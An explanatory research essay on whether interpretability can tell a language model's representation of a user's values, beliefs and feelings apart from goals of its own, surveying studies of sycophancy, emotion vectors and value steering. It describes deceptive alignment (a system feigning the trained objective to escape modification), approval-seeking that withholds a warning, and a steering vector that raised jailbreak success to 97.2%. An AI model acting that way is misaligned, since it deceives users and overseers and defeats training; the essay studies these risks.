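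These experiments used only a few sentence templates, none involving a user, but they suggest how a probe for someone's values might go wrong. At the colour word itself, a linear probe perfectly distinguished sentences about belief from sentences about reality, but the directions that controlled the colour there worked the same way for both. A probe that detects "animal welfare" where the user mentions animals might likewise miss the place that determines whose concern the model is acting on.

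### Whose belief is the reader's?

Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing reader's perspective as the model's own belief. But the reader's answer comes from the story, so the model may only be following the plot. The "reality" in Steele and colleagues' experiments also comes from the text, and they take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs.

In a fantasy story, a king might move the capital of Italy from Milan to Naples without a shepherd hearing the news. The shepherd would still believe the capital is Milan, a reader would know that in the story it is Naples, and the model's answer outside the story would be Rome. In Noor's case, the second and third answers can't differ, because the model's only information about the pitcher comes from the story.

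One way to identify the model's own beliefs is a test proposed in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), which checks whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone. The capital in the fantasy story would fail this test if the model still placed the Italian parliament in Rome after the story ended.

In a closer parallel to chat, the user would be the mistaken character. Suppose a user asks an assistant to edit a file, and the assistant searches the folder and finds that a colleague has deleted it. The user believes the file exists, but the assistant has evidence that it doesn't. Unlike the reader of a story, the assistant would have to act on one belief or the other.

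### When the user states a wrong answer

Studies of sycophancy come closer to measuring the model's own beliefs, because they use questions the model can answer from its training. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each with an incorrect opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, including on some questions they would have got wrong anyway.

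Agreement was lower in all seven models, by 13.6% on average, when Wang and colleagues attributed the same opinion to a third person instead of the user. The models therefore give some special weight to the user, or at least to the word "I". Users' claims to be beginners or professors made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't encode expertise, but their evidence is that the expertise groups overlap in a two-dimensional summary of one late layer. A probe could still find expertise in other dimensions or layers.

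To see at which layer the user's opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues read next-word predictions from each layer, as in the TalkTuner study. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the early layers favoured no answer. The runs with and without an opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer was ahead. The correct answer never built up a strong lead, so "overridden" is slightly misleading. In these runs, the opinion seems to stop the model from settling on the correct answer in the first place. Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion, but they did this at the last layer, which can't show where the effect begins.

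Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the opinion enters earlier. They selected questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. One of their examples has helium as the correct answer, D, and a user who believes it is B, hydrogen. They copied the activations at the last token from the run without an opinion into the run with one, a layer at a time, and measured

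recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Here Δ is the model's score for D minus its score for B. A recovery of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference for D.

A comparison version left out the opinion and swapped the letters for helium and hydrogen, so the model should answer B because B is correct. In this version, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17, so that is where the model retrieves its answer. With the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The opinion is therefore present at the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and it affects which answer the model retrieves.

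A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the user's opinion. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly changed accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, so the heads aren't just copying a letter or a word.

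This is good evidence that the model represents which answer was suggested, but weaker evidence that it represents the user's belief. The researchers had the model begin its reply with the user's own words, "I believe the answer is", so it may partly have been continuing the user's sentence. Repeating the test with "My brother believes the answer is B" would show whether these heads respond to the user in particular.

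### Does the original answer survive?

If researchers could still decode the correct answer while the model agreed with a mistaken user, they could say that the model held one belief and stated another. The evidence that they can decode it is mixed. Chen, Ying and colleagues trained probes on the heads that carry the user's opinion and on the later heads that retrieve the answer. When the user was wrong, the opinion heads encoded the user's answer strongly but not the correct one. The later heads, which encode the correct answer when the user gives no opinion, strongly encoded the user's answer.

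The result differed when users asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative. Only four of the ten most important heads were the same, and several of the new ones strongly encoded the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. But the model had already written the correct answer in its previous turn, so the heads could have been encoding what it had said, whether or not the model still treated that answer as true.

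In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) makes the stronger claim, based on twelve models, that models register a user's error and agree anyway. Pandey compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, and separately compared false statements with true ones. Largely the same attention heads responded to both differences. Silencing those heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

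The experiment suggests that something in these heads helps the model resist a wrong opinion. However, the comparison covers wrong opinions in general, and Gemma-2-2B went along with only 28% of them, so the signal could come mainly from the cases where it resisted. Chen, Ying and colleagues add that heads found this way probably reflect whether a statement is true, rather than what the user thinks. Even a reliable error signal would differ from the original answer, since a model can detect that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without having retrieved Canberra.

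Disabling the opinion heads restores many correct answers, so the model can still produce them. This does not show whether the model represents the correct answer while it is agreeing with the user. To test this, researchers could train a probe for the correct answer on runs without a user opinion, then apply it at every layer to the runs in which the model agrees with the user.

### From beliefs to values

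Pandey also tested contested opinions, which are closer to values because they have no factual answer. When the model agreed with these, many of the same attention heads were involved, but they wrote in a direction almost unrelated to the one for factual errors. A tool that detects when a model goes along with a false belief may therefore miss when it goes along with a user's values.

The design of Noor's story is easier to transfer. Researchers could write conversations in which a user who cares about animal welfare is cooking for a sister who doesn't, and versions in which the sister cares and the user doesn't. A probe that only detected the topic would do no better than chance at identifying who holds the value. Researchers can use similar comparisons to look for separate representations of the two speakers' emotions. Swapping the roles in this way would also strengthen any test that compares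 a model's directions for itself with its directions for others.

A belief can be checked against the world in a way that a goal cannot. If a model says hydrogen because the user does, anyone can verify that the answer is wrong. If it recommends a quiet hotel because the user likes quiet, there is no correct preference to check the recommendation against. An assistant should also normally act on a user's preferences, but it should not adopt their false beliefs. When a model repeats a user's false belief about a fact it would otherwise get right, that is a sign that the user has displaced the model's answer. Recommending the quiet hotel does not show that the model has adopted the user's preference, because a helpful assistant that was only serving the preference would recommend it too.

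Asking the same question without a user's opinion doesn't solve this problem. For a factual question, the answer shows what the model treats as true when nobody is influencing it. For the hotel question, the model might recommend somewhere central because it prefers central hotels itself or because it assumes that most users want to be near the sights, and the recommendation would be the same in both cases. The second reason would be a default guess about the user, like Llama's assumption that users live in the United States.

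## The user's preferences, feelings and values

"What the user wants" can mean several things. Suppose a vegan asks a chatbot for a dinner menu for friends who eat meat. The model could represent what she is asking for, which dishes she would rather serve, how she feels about the evening, and what she cares about in general. Research papers tend to use "preference" for several of these.

A request is what the user asks the model to do. This user asks for a menu but doesn't say whether it may contain meat. A preference is a ranking of options, such as mushroom stew over beef stew. A feeling is a current emotional state, such as nervousness about cooking for six. A value is something the user cares about that shapes many of her preferences. If she is vegan because she cares about animals, that value shapes her preference between the two stews and also her preferences when she buys boots or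 candles.

Any of these can be present without the others. The host might ask for a beef recipe because her friends would enjoy it, without caring any less about animals. Someone who only dislikes the taste of beef would also prefer the mushroom stew, but might buy leather boots. Two vegans might agree about every dish, one for the sake of animals and the other for the climate. A model that represented only the host's food preferences could write her a good menu and still wrongly recommend leather boots. Whether a model helps can also depend partly on what it infers about the user.

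### Requests

There is little interpretability work on requests, perhaps because a request is usually plain from the text. The closest study, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), looks inside Llama-3.1-8B for signs of which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes worked poorly and led to refusals and repetition. Steering with an average of several probes, one for each kind of conflict, worked better. In one setting with a different probe, 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, yet an automatic check counted some of them as successes.

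Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has instructions to include a meat course and the host asks for none. This kind of probe would show which instruction the model was going to follow, but not what the host wanted. The model could represent her wishes correctly and still follow the restaurant's instruction.

### Preferences between options

Behavioural tests suggest that models often fail to tell whose preference is whose. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can infer preferences that users reveal only indirectly. Models were right about the user's own preferences 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences apart from the user's. The second figure is imprecise (plus or minus 11.7 points), but the gap is large. The vegan host is this kind of case, since most of the food preferences in her message belong to her friends.

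Models also did better when the user's preferences fitted a stereotype (48.9%) than when they went against one (33.0%). *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) connects such guesses to the models' activations. When a user mentions celebrating Kwanzaa, or writes "no cap", models shift their recommendations towards a demographic group. The larger the shift, the larger a particular change in the activations, and the researchers could use the direction of that change to suppress the shift. They found an association with a group, which may or may not match what the individual user prefers.

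*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the preferences of individual users. The researchers disable attention heads to measure how much each contributes to outputs that suit the user. They then amplify the difference between the model's predictions with and without the most important heads, which improves personalisation on several benchmarks. The heads clearly carry information from the user's history. But the preferences are about style and topic, and a head that only copied the user's favourite phrases would also get a high score, even though this wouldn't be enough to predict what the user would choose.

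Nobody can observe a preference directly, which is part of the difficulty. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats it as a hidden level of satisfaction with each response and infers it from how the user intervenes. For example, if a model suggests a dinner menu with a cheese course and the user asks for a version without dairy, the user is presumably trying to get a response they would like better. This assumption holds only on average, because a follow-up message may simply move on to another part of the menu.

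Much of the work on "preference" concerns people in general. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025), for example, computes "preference directions" from a dataset of response pairs, one chosen and one rejected. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested how well a probe can predict such choices from the internal states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. A linear probe picked the reply a person had preferred in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs, and a small neural network did so in 64.9%. Always picking the longer reply gave 51.8%.

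The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% with a trained evaluator that always saw the preferred reply first. The evaluator had mostly learned to favour whichever reply came first. In a rerun, its score fell from 94.9% to 19.2% when the two replies were swapped, and averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. Even the corrected figures don't measure an individual's preferences, because the probe learns from many people's choices and would pick the same one of two menus for the vegan host and a steak lover.

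### Feelings

Research on emotions has gone furthest in separating the user from the assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all emotions.

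They then tried the vectors on eight messages where the user's feeling should differ from the tone of a sensible reply, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Readings at the end of the user's message were barely correlated with readings just before the reply (0.11), but the readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content well (0.87). The same vector can reflect the user's emotion at one token and the assistant's a few tokens later.

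However, a reading taken on the user's words doesn't always reflect the user's feelings. In another test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a common painkiller. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading on the user's words rose, though the user was as cheerful as before. The reading reflected the danger of the situation. If the host wrote happily that she would serve raw kidney beans, which are poisonous, a "terrified" reading would not mean she was afraid.

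To separate the two speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which the human's and the assistant's emotions were chosen independently. They computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, both on that speaker's own turns and on the other's. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. But the two sets were nearly orthogonal to each other, so the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

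The model does not seem to have a direction specific to the user's emotions. The vectors were much the same when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". While the host is typing, her nervousness would register along the same direction as the assistant's nervousness would during its reply, so a tool has to track whose turn it is. The vectors for the other speaker also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so a reading of the host's nervousness during the reply could include some of the assistant's reassurance.

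Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's emotion, one that persists when the topic changes. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions. It was right 76% of the time when the speaker was hiding the emotion and 39% when the speaker was discussing a neutral topic, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little to do with emotion, and the researchers concluded that the probe had probably overfitted to its training data. The model may instead retrieve the emotion when it is relevant. In texts about two people with different emotions, the reading for one person's emotion rose again when the text later referred to that person.

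Asking the model is a poor substitute for probing it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states of the assistant, such as happiness and interest, in eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also asked each model to rate these states from 0 to 9 for itself, for "the assistant" and for the user. A model's rating of itself was almost as strongly associated with its rating of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with its rating of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44), even though the model and the assistant should be the same thing. The ratings therefore hardly distinguish the user from the assistant, but the two may often share a mood. The probes measured the assistant's state, not the user's, and Martorell and Bianchi caution that the probes may capture only the emotion the assistant expresses.

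### Directions for human values

I know of no study that has decoded a user's values from a model's activations and checked the result against the model's behavior. The closest attribute to values in SynthSys, the training data of Choi and colleagues, is religious affiliation. Religion can be a clue to someone's values, and it would make sense for a model to leave meat out of a recipe for a user it represents as Jain. But religious affiliation describes group membership, and people of the same religion can disagree about animals.

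Researchers have found directions for values, but none specifically for the user's values. Most of this work relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, including benevolence, power, tradition and universalism. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with similar ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite each other. The host's concern for animals would probably come under universalism.

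Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected a model's answers to 26,334 real user questions that touch on these values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, and the researchers took the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Doing this with no special instructions gave what they call the intrinsic vector. Doing it with a system prompt such as "You value Stimulation" gave the prompted vector. Adding a vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's scores for the matching value on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. The average rise in English was 1.86 points for the intrinsic vectors and 2.44 for the prompted ones.

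The directions common to both kinds of vector roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, which suggests that they capture something about values and not just the vocabulary of a prompt. Prompted vectors differ from intrinsic ones partly in that they increase compliance, so a vector from a prompt about tradition can make a model more compliant as well as more traditional. When Han and colleagues averaged the difference between prompted and intrinsic vectors across all ten values and added it to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the success rate of prompts designed to extract harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark.

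This study measures the values expressed in the model's answers. The system prompt assigns a value to the model, and neither condition specifies the user's values. The intrinsic vectors could still contain some of the user's values by accident. If the host asks how to make her grandmother's pie without butter, a good answer will talk about keeping a family tradition alive, because she cares about it. GPT-4o-mini would label that answer as expressing tradition. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the effect of any one question, but answers would still tend to reflect what the user cares about.

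Two later papers also start from values that the researchers specify. *Steering Geometry* (2026) examines whether vectors from different methods and models fit Schwartz's circle, and how steering towards one value affects the others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adds the vectors for a chosen set of values so that the answers fit a person's profile. This could make a chatbot's answers suit the host better, but someone would first have to specify her values.

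### What the model itself favours

The evidence on a model's own preferences is stronger, because researchers can have a model make thousands of choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and asked it to choose one to complete. They used its choices among 6,000 tasks to estimate each task's utility, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks that task. In an earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the model strongly favoured maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

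Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task. Its predictions correlated with the real utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on topics it wasn't trained on. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text did worse, so the wording of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result. This comparison serves the same purpose as the text floor for user attributes.

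The readings for the same task also changed when the model's role changed. Telling the model "You adore cheese" raised the readings for tasks about cheese, and the changes in the readings had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in its choices. In another test, the researchers edited only the sentence about an interest in a ten-sentence biography in the prompt. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task that matched the interest had the largest change in its reading out of 50 tasks.

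In the most drastic change of role, Gilg and colleagues had the model play an evil character. By default, the probe's readings were 4.5 points lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. When the model played the evil character, they were 1.2 points higher, but the text encoder still scored harmful tasks lower. The readings reversed completely only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the assistant's reply.

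Steering gave the clearest result. The researchers added the probe's weights to the activations for one task and subtracted them for the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the direction, while random vectors of the same size had no effect. The steering methods they tried had no comparable effect on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

These preferences belong to whichever character the model is playing, by default the helpful assistant. The characters partly share a representation of preferences. The probe trained on the default assistant predicted the evil character's choices with a correlation of 0.24, although the two characters' utilities were negatively correlated (−0.15).

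The instruction "You adore cheese" describes the model's character, whereas the vegan host would tell the chatbot that she never eats cheese. A helpful assistant might then favour menus without cheese, so the readings could shift because of her preference rather than the assistant's. The experiments with role instructions can't show whether that happens.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors derived from stories about characters can change Claude Sonnet 4.5's own stated preferences. They asked the model to choose between activities and gave each of 64 activities an Elo rating, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Since a direction that encodes someone else's feelings can also affect the model's choices, finding such a direction does not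 settle whose state it represents.

### Values that users don't state

If researchers trained a probe for whether a user cares about animals, a classifier that looked for the word "vegan" might do just as well. This would be a bigger problem than it is for age, because a vegan asking for a menu almost has to say that she is vegan, while people seldom mention their age. Role-played animal lovers would make the problem worse, because they would probably mention animals in every message.

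A better dataset would let the model infer the value only from a pattern of choices. The user could ask for help with three purchases:

- oat milk or cow's milk
- new synthetic boots or second-hand leather ones
- a soy candle or a beeswax one

Every conversation would include the names of all six products, with the order within each pair randomized, and the user would say only "I'll take the first" or "I'll take the second". Nobody could then infer the user's values by counting words.

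Half of the users would care about animals and choose the animal-free product every time. The others would choose it in two of the three cases, for reasons other than concern for animals. Someone concerned about the climate, for example, might take the oat milk and the soy candle but prefer second-hand leather to new plastic. If each product were the exception equally often, a reader who looked at only one choice could correctly tell whether a user cares about animals at most two thirds of the time. The reader would need all three choices to identify the users who do.

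A linear probe trained on these conversations could classify every user correctly by adding up the three choices, even if the model only stored them separately and had never connected them to a concern for animals. Researchers should therefore train the probe on other conversations, in which users say what they care about, and test it on the purchases. A text classifier trained on the same statements would perform at chance on the purchases, so a probe that did better would be using a connection that the language model had made. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a similar test when they trained probes on introductions and applied them to conversations about food.

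Researchers would also need to find out what the model had concluded, for example by asking it to suggest a birthday present for the user and checking whether it avoids leather wallets and silk scarves. In another version of the test, the user would be buying the same products for her daughter, who chose them. A model that distinguished the two people would attribute the concern for animals to the daughter and draw no conclusion about the mother's values, but the results of *PersonaMem-v2* suggest that many models would confuse mother and daughter.

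## A represented user value and a goal of the model's own

A chatbot that plans a meatless dinner for a vegan host may be acting on her concern for animals or on a goal of its own, and a probe for that concern could score well in both cases. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability research should identify a system's attitude towards a content, such as belief or desire, as well as the content itself. For example, a system might believe that an earthquake has happened or have an earthquake as its goal.

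### What a state does

A represented user value is information that the model holds as a fact about the user and can use when choosing an action. A goal of the model's own determines which action it chooses, based on where each action leads, whoever the user is. Suppose the model represents that a user objects to eating animal products, and then reads that a brand of stock cube contains beef fat. It can infer that she would object to the cube, but that doesn't settle what it will recommend. It will pick a different cube only if it also has a goal, such as pleasing her or sparing animals.

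Chalmers explains that theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or to use (what it causes). The best-known principle about use is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. A probe measures only what a state correlates with, so a probe alone can't identify a goal.

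Philosophers describe the same contrast as a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, and should change if it doesn't. When the world doesn't match a desire, whoever has the desire tries to change the world. A thermostat, which Chalmers uses as a minimal case of a system with goals, has a state of each kind. In a room at 65 degrees, a reading of 60 is an error, but a target of 70 is not, and the thermostat turns on the heating to reach it.

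The model's representation of the host's value is a belief, but it is easy to mistake for a goal of the model's own because the value is a desire. If the host starts eating meat again, the model should update its representation of her. A model with its own goal of protecting animals might instead try to persuade her to stop.

A goal to serve the user is also different from wanting what the user wants. Suppose two friends shop for the host and both buy oat milk, one because the host asked for it and the other because he is vegan. If she asks for cow's milk next week, only the vegan friend will hesitate. This week, though, the aim of finding oat milk guides both friends. A model with a goal to serve the user would similarly have a temporary aim of keeping meat off the menu. To show that a model has adopted the host's value, researchers would therefore have to find a state that selects meat-free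 dishes and also determine whether that state depends on what the model takes her to want.

### Modelling an objective and internalising it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes this problem in networks that training has turned into optimisers. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an optimiser, in this sense, is a system that internally searches through possibilities according to some objective. Developers choose the objective that training rewards, but training selects networks by their outputs, so the network's internal objective may differ from the one the developers chose.

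In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards a system only for the light. As long as nothing else controls the lamp, a system that aims to press the button will behave exactly like one that aims to light the lamp.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways for a network to incorporate the rewarded objective, a distinction they credit to Paul Christiano. In internalisation, training adjusts the network's own objective until it matches the rewarded one. In modelling, the network represents the rewarded objective as a fact about its situation, and its own objective may still differ. A network that only models the rewarded objective can still come to pursue it. Its own objective may change to "point to" whatever objective it has modelled, which they call corrigible alignment, or it may pursue the rewarded objective only as a means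 to its own, which they call deceptive alignment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates deception with a robot in a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five attempts, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three. This strategy works only if the system has an objective that extends beyond each modification, knows what training rewards, and expects training to end.

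A user's value reaches a model differently, as information to be modelled. The host mentions hers in a single conversation, during which the weights don't change. To internalise it in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, the network would need further training, perhaps on many conversations with people who care about animals. But finding the information in the weights wouldn't prove that the model had internalised the value. Hubinger and colleagues note that training can also teach a network things that aren't part of its objective, such as what tasks to expect. If a model learned in training that many users avoid meat, it would still only have a belief about those users.

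### Four models and one vegan host

Four models could all represent the host's value correctly and suggest the same vegetable curry for her party. One has fixed defaults that happen to suit her, one has the goal of serving the user, one has adopted her value as its own, and one uses what it knows about her to win her approval.

Two changes to the story would separate them. In the first, the host says she has started eating meat again and asks for a new menu with her favourite dishes. In the second, she is still vegan and is about to order a wine she is proud of finding, and she asks only what temperature to serve it at. The label doesn't mention that the maker clarifies the wine with a fish product, but the model has this information.

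| Model | How it chooses an answer | She eats meat again | She is about to order the wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defaults | Gives its standard answer to this kind of request | Suggests the curry | Gives the temperature |
| Goal to serve the user | Picks the answer that best fits what she values | Adds meat | Warns her about the fish product |
| Adopted value | Picks the answer that is best for animals | Keeps the menu free of meat | Warns her about the fish product |
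| Approval | Picks the answer that she will like most | Adds meat | Gives the temperature and praises the wine |

Three of these resemble cases described by Hubinger and colleagues. The adopted value corresponds to internalisation, and the goal to serve the user corresponds to corrigible alignment. The model that seeks approval resembles the deceptive case because it uses someone else's objective as a means, but it doesn't need a plan that extends beyond training. The model with fixed defaults isn't an optimiser.

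The predictions in the table depend on the models' beliefs as well as their goals. The model that seeks approval would mention the fish product if it expected a guest to tell her about it. The model that has adopted her value might add meat if it believed that developers retrain models that promote veganism. So models with different goals can give the same answer if their beliefs also differ, which is one reason to look inside the model.

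A model may also follow something that merely accompanies the user's value. The forum post *Do LLMs learn our preferences or just our behaviors* describes an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which the examples in a prompt always expressed kindness formally and fairness casually. When the researchers reversed the styles, nine models followed the value in only 30% of cases on average, and usually followed the style. The models chose correctly when told which option embodied which value. The post concludes that models can represent values but don't learn to act on them from such examples. However, being told about a value is different from working it out, so the models may never have inferred the user's value.

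### Adopting a value for one evening, or for a part

Suppose the host hands the keyboard to her brother, who eats meat and asks for a quick supper for himself. If the model steers him towards lentils, it may have adopted his sister's value for the rest of the conversation. But it may instead have missed the change of user, or assumed there is no meat in the house. The brother could correct these false beliefs by saying who he is and that he has a steak in the fridge. If the model still steered him towards lentils, adoption would be the more likely explanation.

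A goal that lasts for only one conversation is still a goal. It is less worrying than one built in by training, because it can't affect users in other conversations. But an assistant that works alone on a task for hours could do a lot within one conversation.

Role-play raises a different difficulty. Suppose the host asks the model to play an animal-rights campaigner so that she can rehearse an argument with her father. The model then chooses the lines that best defend animals. Defending animals is the campaigner's goal, but it is also how the model gives the host the rehearsal she asked for. Gilg and colleagues found that the readings of their preference probe changed with the model's role, so a probe might detect a concern for animals that lasts only as long as the role-play. One could check by ending the role-play and asking for a beef recipe, but the helpful assistant that answers may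 also be a role, and researchers disagree about whether there is anything behind it.

### Three premises

The argument that interpretability could tell these models apart has three premises:

1. There is a fact about which role a state plays in a model.
2. The role leaves a mark inside the model that researchers could find.
3. A represented user value and an own goal can vary separately.

A tool can distinguish a represented user value from a goal of the model's own only if three premises hold. There must be a fact about which of the two a representation is, or the tool would have nothing to detect. The representation's role must leave a mark inside the model that researchers can find, or they would have to rely on the model's conduct. And the user's value and the model's goal must sometimes vary separately, or researchers could never tell which of them the tool was reading. All three premises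 are open to serious objections.

### Do models have goals beyond the character they enact?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a chat assistant as something like a character in a story. As a language model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with.

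In what Marks and colleagues call the operating-system view, the underlying network, like a simulation engine, has no goals, and any goals belong to the Assistant. In the "shoggoth" view, at the other extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to pursue them. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closest to the truth.

If the operating-system view is right, the model has no goals beyond those of the character it plays. But one can still ask whether the Assistant is serving the host or cares about animals itself. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to a character, even if attributing them to the network is questionable. The four models in the table could be four characters. The difference would matter just as much to users because, as the forum post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out, the character's values help determine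 what an assistant does when it acts on its own.

Some philosophers have broader doubts about beliefs and desires in language models. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts that it is natural to speak loosely of what ChatGPT knows or thinks, but urges caution because such systems work so differently from people. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds that language models have robust internal representations, but finds inconclusive evidence on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more positive about language agents, systems whose beliefs and plans are written in ordinary English. It argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that such agents have both. A possible exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines these states by their roles in a scientific theory of human cognition.

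There is more evidence about models' beliefs than about their desires. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict the model's answers to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. They didn't run the same test for desires.

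Chalmers avoids most of this dispute by using a broader notion of a goal, one that doesn't require a mind and that even a thermostat can have. This notion is enough for the premise, since a goal defined by its causal role doesn't have to be conscious or resemble a human desire. But it doesn't guarantee a clear answer, and Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave it indeterminate what a state represents. If a model served the host on some prompts and promoted animal welfare on others, it might have no single goal, and researchers could only say which role the state played on each prompt.

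An experiment described by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to decide the model's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it dislikes. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test. Before assistant training, however, the same network gave the two results roughly equal probability.

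The result counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which the network only predicts text. But the network may still have no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues suggest that it might instead have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits might affect everything the network writes.

Their intermediate "router" view poses the greatest problem for a tool that reads goals. If training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn a simple mechanism that chooses whichever character the current user finds engaging, even if no character has engagement as its goal. For the vegan host, the mechanism might choose a passionate animal lover. That character would share her concern for animals, but the mechanism would have chosen it because it keeps her talking. A tool that read only the character's goals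 would report an adopted value and miss the mechanism, which is the part that resembles seeking approval.

### Is the goal in any one place?

A model's weights and its input text determine the probability of every possible answer. If two models would answer the same message differently because one represents a value as the user's and the other has it as a goal of its own, their weights must differ. But that difference may be too spread out for anyone to find. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1989), in a classic discussion cited by Chalmers, argued that some neural networks store everything they have learned across the same connections, so no separate part of the network is the belief behind a given action. Goals could be spread out in the same way.

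The role may also leave little trace in the activations. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. The host's value has to be in the activations, but a tendency to serve her, or to protect animals, could lie in how the weights process that information. When she asks for her first menu, a model that aims to serve her and one that aims to protect animals could have very similar activations, and the difference might become apparent only when she started eating meat again.

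Probes also have a problem with goals, because training a probe requires labels. Researchers know which conversations mention a vegan, but they don't know which goal a model was pursuing unless they trained it to have a particular one. For this reason, Chalmers thinks probing doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

He replies to the argument about neural networks that a system can have beliefs and goals even if its architecture isn't built around them. That supports describing a network in terms of goals, but it doesn't help anyone find them. The experiments on preferences are more encouraging, because Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choice of task by steering with a single direction. At least some of what selects its actions is therefore compact enough to find and change. Their steering had no comparable effect on a much larger model.

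Some evidence also suggests that a value learned in training is represented differently from one supplied by a prompt. Han and colleagues found that some MLP neurons contribute to what their intrinsic and prompted value vectors have in common, and others to what distinguishes them. The part specific to the intrinsic vectors made the wording more varied, whereas the part specific to the prompted vectors increased compliance.

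If a similar compliance component appeared when a model acted on a user's value, that might mean the model was serving the user and had not adopted the value as its own. This is speculative, because those prompts contained nothing about the user's values.

### Can the user's value change without the model's goal?

A model might use the same representation for its own concern for animals and for anyone else's. Researchers who tried to change its representation of the user's value would then also change the model's own goal. Sharing would be efficient, because the model needs the same knowledge about leather and gelatine to help a vegan as to act on its own concern. In their work on emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the user and the assistant shared the same directions, which also makes sharing plausible here.

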